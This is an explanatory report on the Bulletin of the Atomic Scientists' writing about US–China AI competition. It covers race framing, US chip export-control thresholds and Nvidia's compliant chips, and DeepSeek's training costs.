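# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on US–China AI competition and chip export controls

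## What is the Bulletin, and what has it published on US–China AI competition?

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is a nonprofit publication in Chicago about human-made dangers: nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). Its contributors, many of them outside experts, have written about AI competition between the United States and China, US export controls on advanced computer chips, and limits on military AI. They do not all agree.

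Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, started the Bulletin at the University of Chicago in 1945, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's article *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The Bulletin also counts Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer among its founders. The first issue, a mimeographed newsletter, came out that December, four months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to its "About us" page, the Bulletin's original aims were to help the public understand what the bombings meant and to urge scientists to help shape policy.

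The newsletter grew into a magazine and then a website. The website is free, and more than 500,000 people read it each month, according to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*. The magazine comes out every two months for subscribers, and 7,500 libraries carry it.

The Bulletin is best known for the Doomsday Clock, which it created in 1947. The time left until midnight represents how close the world is to global catastrophe. The Science and Security Board, a panel of experts on nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, sets the Clock every year. It consults the Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. In its statement of 27 January, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Science and Security Board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to 85, the closest it has ever been to midnight. The board weighs all its subjects together, so the change can't be attributed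 to AI alone.

### Whose view a piece expresses

The Board's annual statement is a collective judgement, but most other texts in the Bulletin express only the view of the person who signed them. The site's labels do little to show whose view that is. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), which called for layered defences against AI-enabled biological weapons, was labelled "Opinion". The essay presents Guerra's argument, although a staff editor, Matt Field, handled it.

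The Bulletin labels articles by both outside contributors and staff "Analysis", so the byline is a better guide to which of them wrote a piece. The label appears on Sherman (2026), *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, an essay by a contributor, and on Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), *AI for peace*, in which two Bulletin editors describe a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican.

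An essay by a member of the Science and Security Board is not automatically a Board statement. Herbert Lin has joined the Board, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What's new at the Bulletin* page. But Slovic and Lin (2026) were giving their own views in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, which describes how current AI systems could help trigger a nuclear war.

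Answers in an interview express the guest's views, while news reporters mostly relay what other people think. Two smaller groups of writers also contribute to the AI coverage. Editorial fellows write on a set subject. Mecklin (2026), in *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow*, advertised one place for disruptive technology and AI, to be filled by the editor-in-chief after consulting the chief executive and editorial staff. Sharon Weinberger has since replaced John Mecklin as editor-in-chief. The Bulletin also invites essays and opinion pieces from rising experts through *Voices of Tomorrow*.

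### Why a nuclear publication writes about AI

According to the "About us" page of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its founders expected other dangerous inventions to follow the atomic bomb out of "the Pandora's Box of modern science", so its subject included new technologies from the start. In a year-end newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), the disruptive technologies editor, Sara Goudarzi, wrote that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" in the Bulletin's 2023 coverage.

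The Bulletin also links AI directly to nuclear weapons. The Board observed in January 2026 that the United States, Russia and China are all building AI into their defence sectors. It asked the three governments to discuss guidelines, particularly for nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits orders. Slovic and Lin argue that the danger lies in the people who use the software. In a crisis, they say, AI can amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

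AI can also do damage from outside the military. Ethan Beaty won the Bulletin's 2025 award for young writers with an article on AI-generated misinformation in emergencies. One of his examples is a fake audio clip of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which appeared during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Mecklin praised the article in the annual report and said the clip had increased the possibility of nuclear war. That is hard to assess without knowing whether anyone in either government believed the clip, but it is easy to see how a cheap forgery could lead to a nuclear crisis.

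### Chips, compute and export controls

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training a model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until its output improves, and every adjustment takes calculation. Each use of the finished model takes further calculation. An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs huge numbers of these operations at once. *Compute* is the amount of calculation available to a developer. A developer with little compute has to train smaller models, wait longer or find methods that need less calculation.

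AI chips are in short supply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as "a binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing because demand is growing exponentially and new factories take years to build. CNAS concludes that the shortage gives the United States more leverage and more reason to care where each chip goes. The amount of leverage depends on what Chinese companies can make themselves, obtain elsewhere or do without.

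Governments use that leverage through export controls, which are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The Bulletin's readers knew about these controls long before AI chips became a concern, because governments also use them to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. *Protectionist export controls could be bad for nonproliferation* (Cho, 2018) notes that the American rules restrict items such as rocket engines for nuclear missiles and pressure sensors for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The article discusses a defence act that President Trump signed in August 2018. The act added an openly economic purpose to the older security purpose of export controls, and required officials to look into further controls on emerging technologies.

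CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes two main kinds of control on semiconductors. Under list-based controls, an exporter needs a licence to send listed chips or chipmaking equipment to any Chinese entity, public or private. End-use and end-user controls apply to forbidden purposes and customers. An exporter therefore has to check what the product is, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If any answer brings the sale under a control, the exporter applies for a licence, which a licensing officer can refuse. Whether a chip itself is controlled often depends on a performance threshold, the technical limit above which it needs a licence.

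The United States applied these tools to Chinese computing in October 2022. With the new rule, officials wanted to make it harder for China to buy advanced chips, to build and run supercomputers, and to produce advanced chips of its own, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase and Manufacture High-End Chips* in the *American Journal of International Law*.

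Chips suit export controls because they are physical goods that have to be shipped. Sherman argues that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. One country's controls also do little if a buyer can get the same item from another country, so states coordinate through multilateral export control regimes, whose members agree on common lists and enforce them under their own laws. Stewart (2024), in *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech good enough?*, considers these regimes insufficient on their own for emerging technology.

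### The pieces, 2024–2026

This selection from the Bulletin's much larger output covers the US–China contest, American AI policy, and the military and nuclear risks that the two countries share. Several pieces come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *artificial intelligence* page, which lists articles from newest to oldest without dates, so their timing is approximate. Three more come from newsletters. One from October 2025 announced *The AI Power Trip* (2025), and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) presented a group of magazine essays in another from New Year's Day 2026.

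| Date | Author | Type | Subject | Thesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, before November | Klyman and Piliero | Essay | AI and the atomic bomb | The analogy captures some things about AI and misses others |
| September 2024 | Stewart | Outside expert's essay | New US controls on chip and quantum technology | Keep the multilateral regimes, but build a better way to coordinate controls on emerging technology |
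| Late 2024 | Goudarzi | Staff article | Trump's return and technology | The new presidency could affect emerging and disruptive technologies |
| Winter 2024–25 | Falcone | Essay, "Memo to Trump" | Nuclear command and control | The government needs AI guidelines specific to this field |
| Winter 2024–25 | Cetin | Essay, "Memo to Trump" | Open-source AI | The United States can shape AI's future by embracing open development |
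| Winter 2024–25 | Scheirer | Essay, "Memo to Trump" | Priorities for AI policy | Policy should address real concerns, not speculative ones |
| October 2025 | Hsu | Reporting | The new fee for H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers | Economists and immigration experts expect severe harm to American AI innovation |
| By January 2026 | Ó hÉigeartaigh | Magazine essay | Catastrophic AI risk | As AI becomes entangled in geopolitics, the need for independent voices grows |
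| By January 2026 | Olvera | Magazine essay by an editorial fellow | AI governance and research | Choices that leaders make now could last for generations |
| 27 January 2026 | Science and Security Board | Board statement | The Doomsday Clock | The United States, Russia and China should discuss guidelines for military AI |
| 28 June 2026 | Sherman | Analysis by a contributor | Export controls on AI models | Controls work far less well on software than on goods |
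| 17 July 2026 | Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin | Analysis by staff | The Vatican meeting | Participants urged leaders to halt both the AI and the nuclear arms race |
| 2 October 2026 | Slovic and Lin | Analysis | AI in a nuclear crisis | Current AI could help to start a nuclear war without superintelligence or malice |

These authors have different concerns. Walter Scheirer wanted the incoming Trump administration to set aside speculative concerns. A year later, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an expert on AI governance, treated catastrophic risk from AI as a reason for the Bulletin to do more. Ozan Ahmet Cetin's advice to embrace open-source development is also in tension with the reasoning behind export controls. When a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, including in China.

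Chips are only one input to AI research. An expert quoted in Jeremy Hsu's report said that American AI research has benefited enormously from the steady arrival of foreign talent. If so, a visa fee could reduce the advantage that the United States tries to protect by withholding chips.

### The AI Power Trip

Sherman's essay belongs to *The AI Power Trip*, a year-long series that the Bulletin announced in October 2025. The series is about how the people and organisations that develop AI are gaining control over governance, information, energy resources and the military-industrial complex. Its description does not mention China, but the US–China rivalry becomes relevant where company power and state policy meet, as when Washington applies export controls to an American company's models.

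The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pays for the series. Its grant page, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), lists a recommended amount of $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, information control and military systems. The Bulletin's revenue was $3.5 million in the financial year ending June 2025, with 19 per cent coming from foundation grants. The award equals about 9 per cent of that year's revenue, or nearly half of the foundation grants.

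In October 2025, about two weeks after the Bulletin announced the series, the Future of Life Institute, which funds it, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed, according to the institute's *Open letters* page. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, has also written for the Bulletin, with Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky.

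None of this shows that the institute shaped any particular article. But the grant set the subject in advance, and a series about how AI developers gain power is likely to contain more criticism of them than support. That is a reason to read Sherman's essay with a possible slant in mind, though its claim about software controls can be judged on the historical record. Stewart's essay and the "Memo to Trump" pieces, also in the table, came out months before the grant, so the link does not extend to them.

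## Is US–China AI competition a race?

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. This is a stronger claim than saying that the countries compete, because two countries can compete in a technology for decades without either of them winning. Race framing assumes that both countries have the same goal, that there is a finish line, that the winner gains a lasting advantage, and that slowing down puts a country at a disadvantage.

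The US government adopted the race framing in July 2025 in its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that the plan recalls the space race and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win this race too. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the plan promises that whichever country achieves dominance will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages.

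Some of these assumptions can be true even if others are false. The space race had a finish line, which the United States crossed in 1969, but the Soviet Union remained a military rival for another two decades. An arms race has no finish line, yet a country that stops arming may still end up weaker than its rival. Showing that AI has no finish line therefore doesn't show that a country can slow down without being put at a disadvantage.

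### Where a lead comes from

The Bulletin's September 2023 magazine issue on AI included *Emerging military technology expert Paul Scharre on global power dynamics* (Mecklin, 2023), an interview with Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon team behind the military's first policy on autonomous weapons. A Bulletin newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) presented the interview as a matter-of-fact account of "the struggle for world leadership in the age of artificial intelligence", chiefly between the United States and China.

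Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* argues for taking that struggle seriously. In a passage that TIME quotes, he warned that if the United States moved too slowly, it could lose military dominance in a critical technology to "a rising and revisionist China". His argument is about the risk of slowing down and doesn't assume that the competition has an end.

Scharre also told the Council on Foreign Relations that machine learning has three technical inputs: data, computing hardware and algorithms. Algorithms are hard to keep from a rival, he said, so a country's technical advantage has to come from data or hardware. A country also needs researchers, who are scarce, and institutions that can turn these resources into useful applications.

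In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Scharre disputed that the two countries are in a spending arms race. He said that AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the US Defense Department's budget, and that the real competition is over whose organisations can adopt the technology. The budget figure is weak evidence, because private companies pay for most AI development. His point about adoption is stronger, because a military with slightly worse models could still be ahead if it used them better.

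Jeremy Hsu's Bulletin article *How Trump's new H-1B fee will hurt Silicon Valley and AI startups* (2025) is about the supply of researchers. President Trump had just announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visa applications, and his administration also wanted to select applicants by wage. According to a summary by CSET, whose analyst Luke Koslosky contributed to the article, the two changes could undermine US leadership in AI by restricting access to foreign talent. Startups would presumably suffer most, since they have less money for fees and high salaries.

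AIP's *The Week of Sept 22, 2025* (2025) reported that Trump said companies' reliance on foreign workers had taken opportunities from Americans, discouraged Americans from scientific careers and thereby created a national security threat. The administration was also vague about recruitment. Kraus (2025) reported that when someone at a July event called "Winning the AI Race" asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, how the government would attract the world's best AI researchers, he talked mostly about electricians and other workers who build and maintain infrastructure.

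Hsu's article came out two weeks after the announcement, so the economists in it could only predict harm, based on past US reliance on immigrants. The effect on competition with China also depends on where people go instead. If a researcher takes a job in London, the United States loses that person's work but China doesn't gain it.

### The comparison with the atomic bomb

For the Bulletin, the obvious precedent for an AI race is the nuclear arms race. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) listed ten similarities and ten differences between the two technologies and concluded that the differences matter more. The columns below are separate lists, so entries in the same row do not correspond.

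| Nuclear weapons and AI both | Only AI |
| --- | --- |
| pose catastrophic risks | is general-purpose |
| have peaceful and violent uses | is not highly regulated |
| offer great powers an edge | offers advantages that do not level off |
| have led to arms races | is decentralised |
| could end in mutual assured destruction | is often free for anyone to download |
| are useful to armed forces | has so far not killed people on a mass scale |
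| create a risk of miscalculation | is led by the private sector |
| can revolutionise warfare | gains from other emerging technologies |
| evolve rapidly | can resemble human intelligence |
| can end up with third parties | is becoming much cheaper |

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on physical inputs, which Klyman and Piliero consider the most useful similarity for control. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model requires AI chips. Few countries could ever produce nuclear fuel on an industrial scale, and few developers have enough compute to train an advanced model. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute in 2024.

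After that, the comparison with nuclear technology fails. A nuclear power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so inspectors can distinguish ordinary power generation from these activities. The United States relies on that distinction in energy agreements with nearly 50 countries. AI has no equivalent, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin without any change of mode.

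AI also spreads more easily. Intelligence agencies can notice when reactors, centrifuges and scientists cross a border, but a model is a file, and its movement is harder to notice. Once a developer has released a model openly, nobody can recall it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. Governments don't have a monopoly on the technology either. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

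Two of the differences have opposite implications for whether a lead would last. Once a country has enough nuclear warheads to destroy any opponent, more warheads add little. If the advantages of AI never level off, as Klyman and Piliero suggest, a country always has a reason to keep developing it. But if models are also openly available and getting cheaper, the country behind can catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost. Klyman and Piliero did not say which effect is stronger, and the case for racing depends heavily on that.

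Their own advice was to regulate behaviour, since governments will mostly fail to contain the technology. They pointed to several precedents:

- In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means. A similar statement could limit the use of AI in influence operations.
- The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement requires each side to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could do the same for AI accidents or for the start of large training runs.
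- Under the Outer Space Treaty, states answer for what their companies do in space, which gives them a reason to supervise those companies.
- The United States shared permissive action links, which are cryptographic locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, has called for an AI equivalent: a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use.

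They also wanted companies to use secure facilities to assess the risks of advanced systems before releasing them, much as laboratories must when studying lethal pathogens. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) similarly criticizes the nuclear model for raising expectations too high and distracting from rules for particular sectors.

The last of those precedents is relevant to whether the competition is a race, because in a pure race no runner helps another. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but each was safer if the other's weapons could not go off without authorisation.

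### Competition and safety in the Clock statements

The Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sees the rivalry itself as a danger. In January 2026 it wrote that international understandings were collapsing, "accelerating a winner-takes-all great power competition". It was describing relations among the major powers in general. It argued that such competition undermines cooperation on nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and AI. The board warned that a zero-sum approach makes global catastrophe more likely, and it did not accept that a winner really would take all.

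The board criticized Trump for revoking his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, calling the move "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety". In a longer section, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board added that other major powers had the same priorities, and reported that the US government and industry lobbyists were pressing the European Union to delay or weaken parts of its AI Act.

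In a press release by Starkey (2026), board member Steve Fetter said that the emphasis on technological competition makes it harder to build the cooperation that countries need to identify and reduce risks. He also objected to cuts in research funding and attacks on universities. The experts in Hsu's article similarly feared that the United States was damaging its own research base while trying to stay ahead.

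The board's longer section gives no Chinese example of innovation taking priority over safety, so the claim about other powers has little support. There are also signs of change in China. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from December, that Chinese AI companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

A year earlier, the board's main statement, *Closer than ever* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), discussed AI in military targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East, AI-designed biological weapons and misinformation. It singled out space as an area of competition among major powers, with China and Russia developing anti-satellite weapons. It did not criticize any government for putting AI innovation before safety. Herbert Lin's comments in the accompanying press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight*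 (Dombovari, 2025), were also about AI in weapons and the spread of false information.

Timing accounts for part of the change, because Trump revoked the safety order on 20 January 2025, eight days before the board published that year's statement. In both years the board proposed much the same remedy, asking the United States, China and Russia to talk.

### The case for trying to win

Writers elsewhere have made a stronger case for competing hard, starting from military power. Charles Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that AI will profoundly change what makes a country militarily strong, and that the United States and Europe need to reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) compares the stakes with how nuclear weapons transformed twentieth-century politics.

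The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party is investing in military and technological capabilities for goals that conflict fundamentally with American ones, and that the party is planning to invade Taiwan. If so, a US slowdown would shift power towards a government that might use it. NIPP doesn't think an agreement would solve this. It argues that China favours international arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage over countries that comply.

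That is a serious argument, and it does not depend on superintelligence or on a finish line. NIPP's reading of Chinese intentions is hard to prove, but part of the argument holds without it. If American officials could not check whether China was complying with a limit, they would have reason to be cautious whatever Beijing intended. Klyman and Piliero observe that nothing separates civilian from military AI, which suggests that checking would be difficult. They also observe that advanced models require large numbers of chips, which suggests that inspectors could at least count the chips.

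NIPP is unhappy with the official account of the race. It complains that the AI Action Plan mentions China only twice, and that neither mention addresses the political goals Beijing might pursue with advanced technology.

A lasting advantage is the hardest part of the case to establish. Lawfare argues that military research can bring a temporary battlefield advantage, but that weapons have historically spread fast to other countries able to build them. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. The best counterargument is that AI can help develop better AI, so a small lead could grow. That would happen only if the leader's gains built up faster than its rivals could copy them.

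### Different goals and commercial interests

Some critics doubt that China is racing toward the same goal as the United States. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) attributes the popular account of the race to American technology magnates and their supporters in government. In that account, the first country to build a superintelligence will dominate the world, so the United States must do whatever it takes to be first. Kulacki, who works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that China has different goals and that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, does not drive Communist Party policy.

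Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes three kinds of race: an arms race, in which countries rely on secrecy and denial; an innovation race, which has many winners; and a platform race, in which success depends on how many people build on a country's technology. It argues that the United States is investing in the arms race while China increasingly competes in the other two. As evidence, it cites China's 54 per cent share of the world's industrial robot installations and its lead in 66 of the 74 critical technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks. The robot figure is stronger evidence, because the institute's tracker counts highly cited research papers rather than working products.

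But China's different path may not be entirely a choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it both to Beijing's policy focus and to constraints on the industry. A developer who cannot get enough chips has good reason to work on cheap, efficient models and practical applications, and might pursue the most powerful models if the chips became available. China's different goals also do little to weaken the military argument, because it could gain a great deal of military strength from AI in factories, logistics and drones without aiming at superintelligence.

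Other critics look at who benefits from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement in which the technology executive Alexandr Wang told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. The investor Marc Andreessen similarly called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against AI safety regulation.

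A company's interest in an argument gives officials reason to check whether a policy presented as a way to beat China would mainly help one American company beat another, though that interest doesn't make the argument false. Historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, with money and physical limits as the only real constraints. His description qualifies Klyman and Piliero's picture of a decentralised industry, because many companies build AI models but few can compete to build the most advanced ones.

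Klyman and Piliero thought that computing power allowed the United States and China to decide what controls to place on advanced AI. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern the technology.

### The gap in late 2026

The United States is ahead in the models themselves. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which trail the American leaders by some months. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly worry that these are becoming too powerful to launch safely, according to a caption in Thorbecke's column. The gap between public models therefore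 probably understates the American lead, although Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download, and that is still roughly true. The United States is ahead, but it has not been able to stop others from soon gaining similar capabilities. A lead of a few months could be decisive in a cyberattack that exploits a flaw before anyone has fixed it, but matter much less in a factory that takes years to reorganise around AI.

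With a lead of some months, American developers could also slow down a little for safety testing and still be ahead of China. But in September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down. An American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company, and its lead over that competitor may be only weeks.

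## Do chip export controls work, and what did DeepSeek show?

American officials use export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China and so slow its development and military use of AI. Whether the controls work is hard to judge because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built if they could buy any chip. So when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, some people concluded that the controls had failed, and others that the United States should tighten them.

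### The rule of 7 October 2022

For nearly 30 years the United States had aimed to keep China one or two generations behind, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains*. Officials raised the export limit as technology improved, so American companies could keep selling older products. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that approach in September 2022. In a speech quoted in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, he said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new rule.

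It began with a performance threshold. An exporter needed a licence to send China a chip that met two conditions at once:

- **Processing score.** The chip scored 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations that the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- **Link speed.** The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which constantly have to share results, so a slow link leaves fast chips waiting.

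BIS also restricted the machines used to make advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and advanced memory chips. Without these limits, a ban on Nvidia's products would have given Chinese chipmakers a captive market. In some cases officials would refuse a licence by default, according to *Export Control*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

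Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would have missed most of them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Lawfare notes that every chip factory uses at least some American equipment, so the rule covers every advanced GPU in the world.

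Washington had a great deal of power, but CNAS (2023) called the controls "a risky gamble" because no other country had backed them. It urged officials to win over the other producer countries whose companies could replace American suppliers.

### How Nvidia stayed under the limit

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992, and the chip's link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell it to China.

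About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800. It had the same processing score, but Nvidia had slowed its link to 400 gigabytes per second, so the chip needed no licence. Nvidia then did the same with its next chip, the H100, and called the Chinese version the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 threshold? | Licence under the 2023 threshold? |
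| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

The threshold worked so badly that a Chinese company could freely buy the H800 but not the A100, even though the H800's processing score was more than three times as high.

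BIS revised the rule on 17 October 2023 to close loopholes and account for newer technology, as TIME reported in *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China* (2023). It dropped the condition on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also set lower limits for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise combine several small chips into a powerful one. The revision added dozens of items to the list of restricted chipmaking equipment and blacklisted 13 Chinese companies, according to CEPA's *The US Goes All In on China Chip Controls*. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 8 per cent.

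Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the revised rule's lowest limit of 2,400 for a chip of its size. This time Nvidia had to give up most of the H100's processing power to comply, so the revision had some effect. But the H20 kept a fast link and very fast memory, which matter a lot for running a finished model.

### Stewart's case for better coordination

In September 2024 BIS issued another set of controls, and Ian J. Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, asked in the Bulletin whether they were good enough. The rules covered quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, 3D printing of metal parts and a transistor design used in the smallest chips, but did not change the threshold for AI chips.

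They also contained a licence exception that Fortnam (2024) called novel in *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners*. If a country adopted comparable controls, American companies could send it the newly listed goods without applying for a licence each time. This gave allies a reason to copy the American rules, and it bypassed the multilateral export control regimes that would once have drawn up the list.

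Brockmann and Héau describe four main regimes in *The multilateral export control regimes*. Three cover nuclear technology, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, respectively. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses. Advanced chips fall under Wassenaar. Stewart complains that since the Cold War, export controls have mainly targeted "so-called rogue states", such as North Korea and Iran, and non-state actors. China and Russia present different problems. In his view, China is trying to turn emerging technology into weapons with the help of its whole society, while Russia is seeking parts to continue its war.

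An export control system built for North Korea would struggle to restrict chip sales to China. Few members lost much trade by refusing to sell centrifuge parts to North Korea, but China is one of the world's largest buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

The regimes also work by consensus, and Russia belongs to three of the four. Russia has begun to block controls that members would normally have agreed on, according to Just Security (2025). Even without a veto, adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years (CSIS, *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*), whereas Nvidia brought out the A800 in about a month.

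Stewart would keep the existing regimes and add an international mechanism for coordinating controls on emerging technology. He had already argued for a new multilateral trade review regime in *Export Controls in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2023).

Governments have since coordinated some of their controls without creating the new institution. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others now have largely matching but legally separate controls on quantum technology, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, found no significant effort to dismantle the old regimes in 2024.

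Stewart's proposal would help most where other countries control part of the supply, such as the machines that print the most advanced chips, which the Dutch company ASML makes. The proposal would have done little about the H800, because Washington already had legal power over the world's supply of AI chips but had set the wrong limit.

### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through a problem before answering. Both are open-weight models.

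R1 was roughly as good as o1, which OpenAI had released the previous September, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). By 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day.

Much of the shock came from one number. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which it calculated from the hours that its H800 chips had run:

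| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

With 2,048 chips, that comes to about 57 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek said the total left out its earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At roughly $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $60 million, though their owner could reuse them for other models. Further training for R1 cost another $294,000, according to a paper DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025.

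The $5.576 million is the cost of one successful run for a company that already had the chips, the staff and a working method. A newcomer would have to spend far more. The figure is still low for a model of that quality, and DeepSeek's report largely explains why. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, and DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which take less calculation than the usual 16-bit ones.

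Outsiders have found the claim plausible but hard to confirm. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* calculated that the company's methods could produce the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, and found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. It also warned that investigators can't easily tell from a finished model which chips trained it. A company that had used banned chips could therefore publish much the same report.

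### Did the controls fail?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, because engineers short of compute had learned to use it more efficiently. Meanwhile, American chipmakers were losing sales.

Some technical evidence supports this. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips, and designed V3 to limit how much data had to travel between servers. They might have put less work into these measures if they had had faster links and more chips.

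Scarcity was only one reason for DeepSeek's efficiency. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House science committee that some of DeepSeek's methods came from the trading firm High-Flyer. Trading firms that rely on machine learning, he explained, routinely do intense research on making their data centres faster. High-Flyer was building large computing clusters before October 2022. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejected the idea that DeepSeek had made huge numbers of advanced chips unnecessary.

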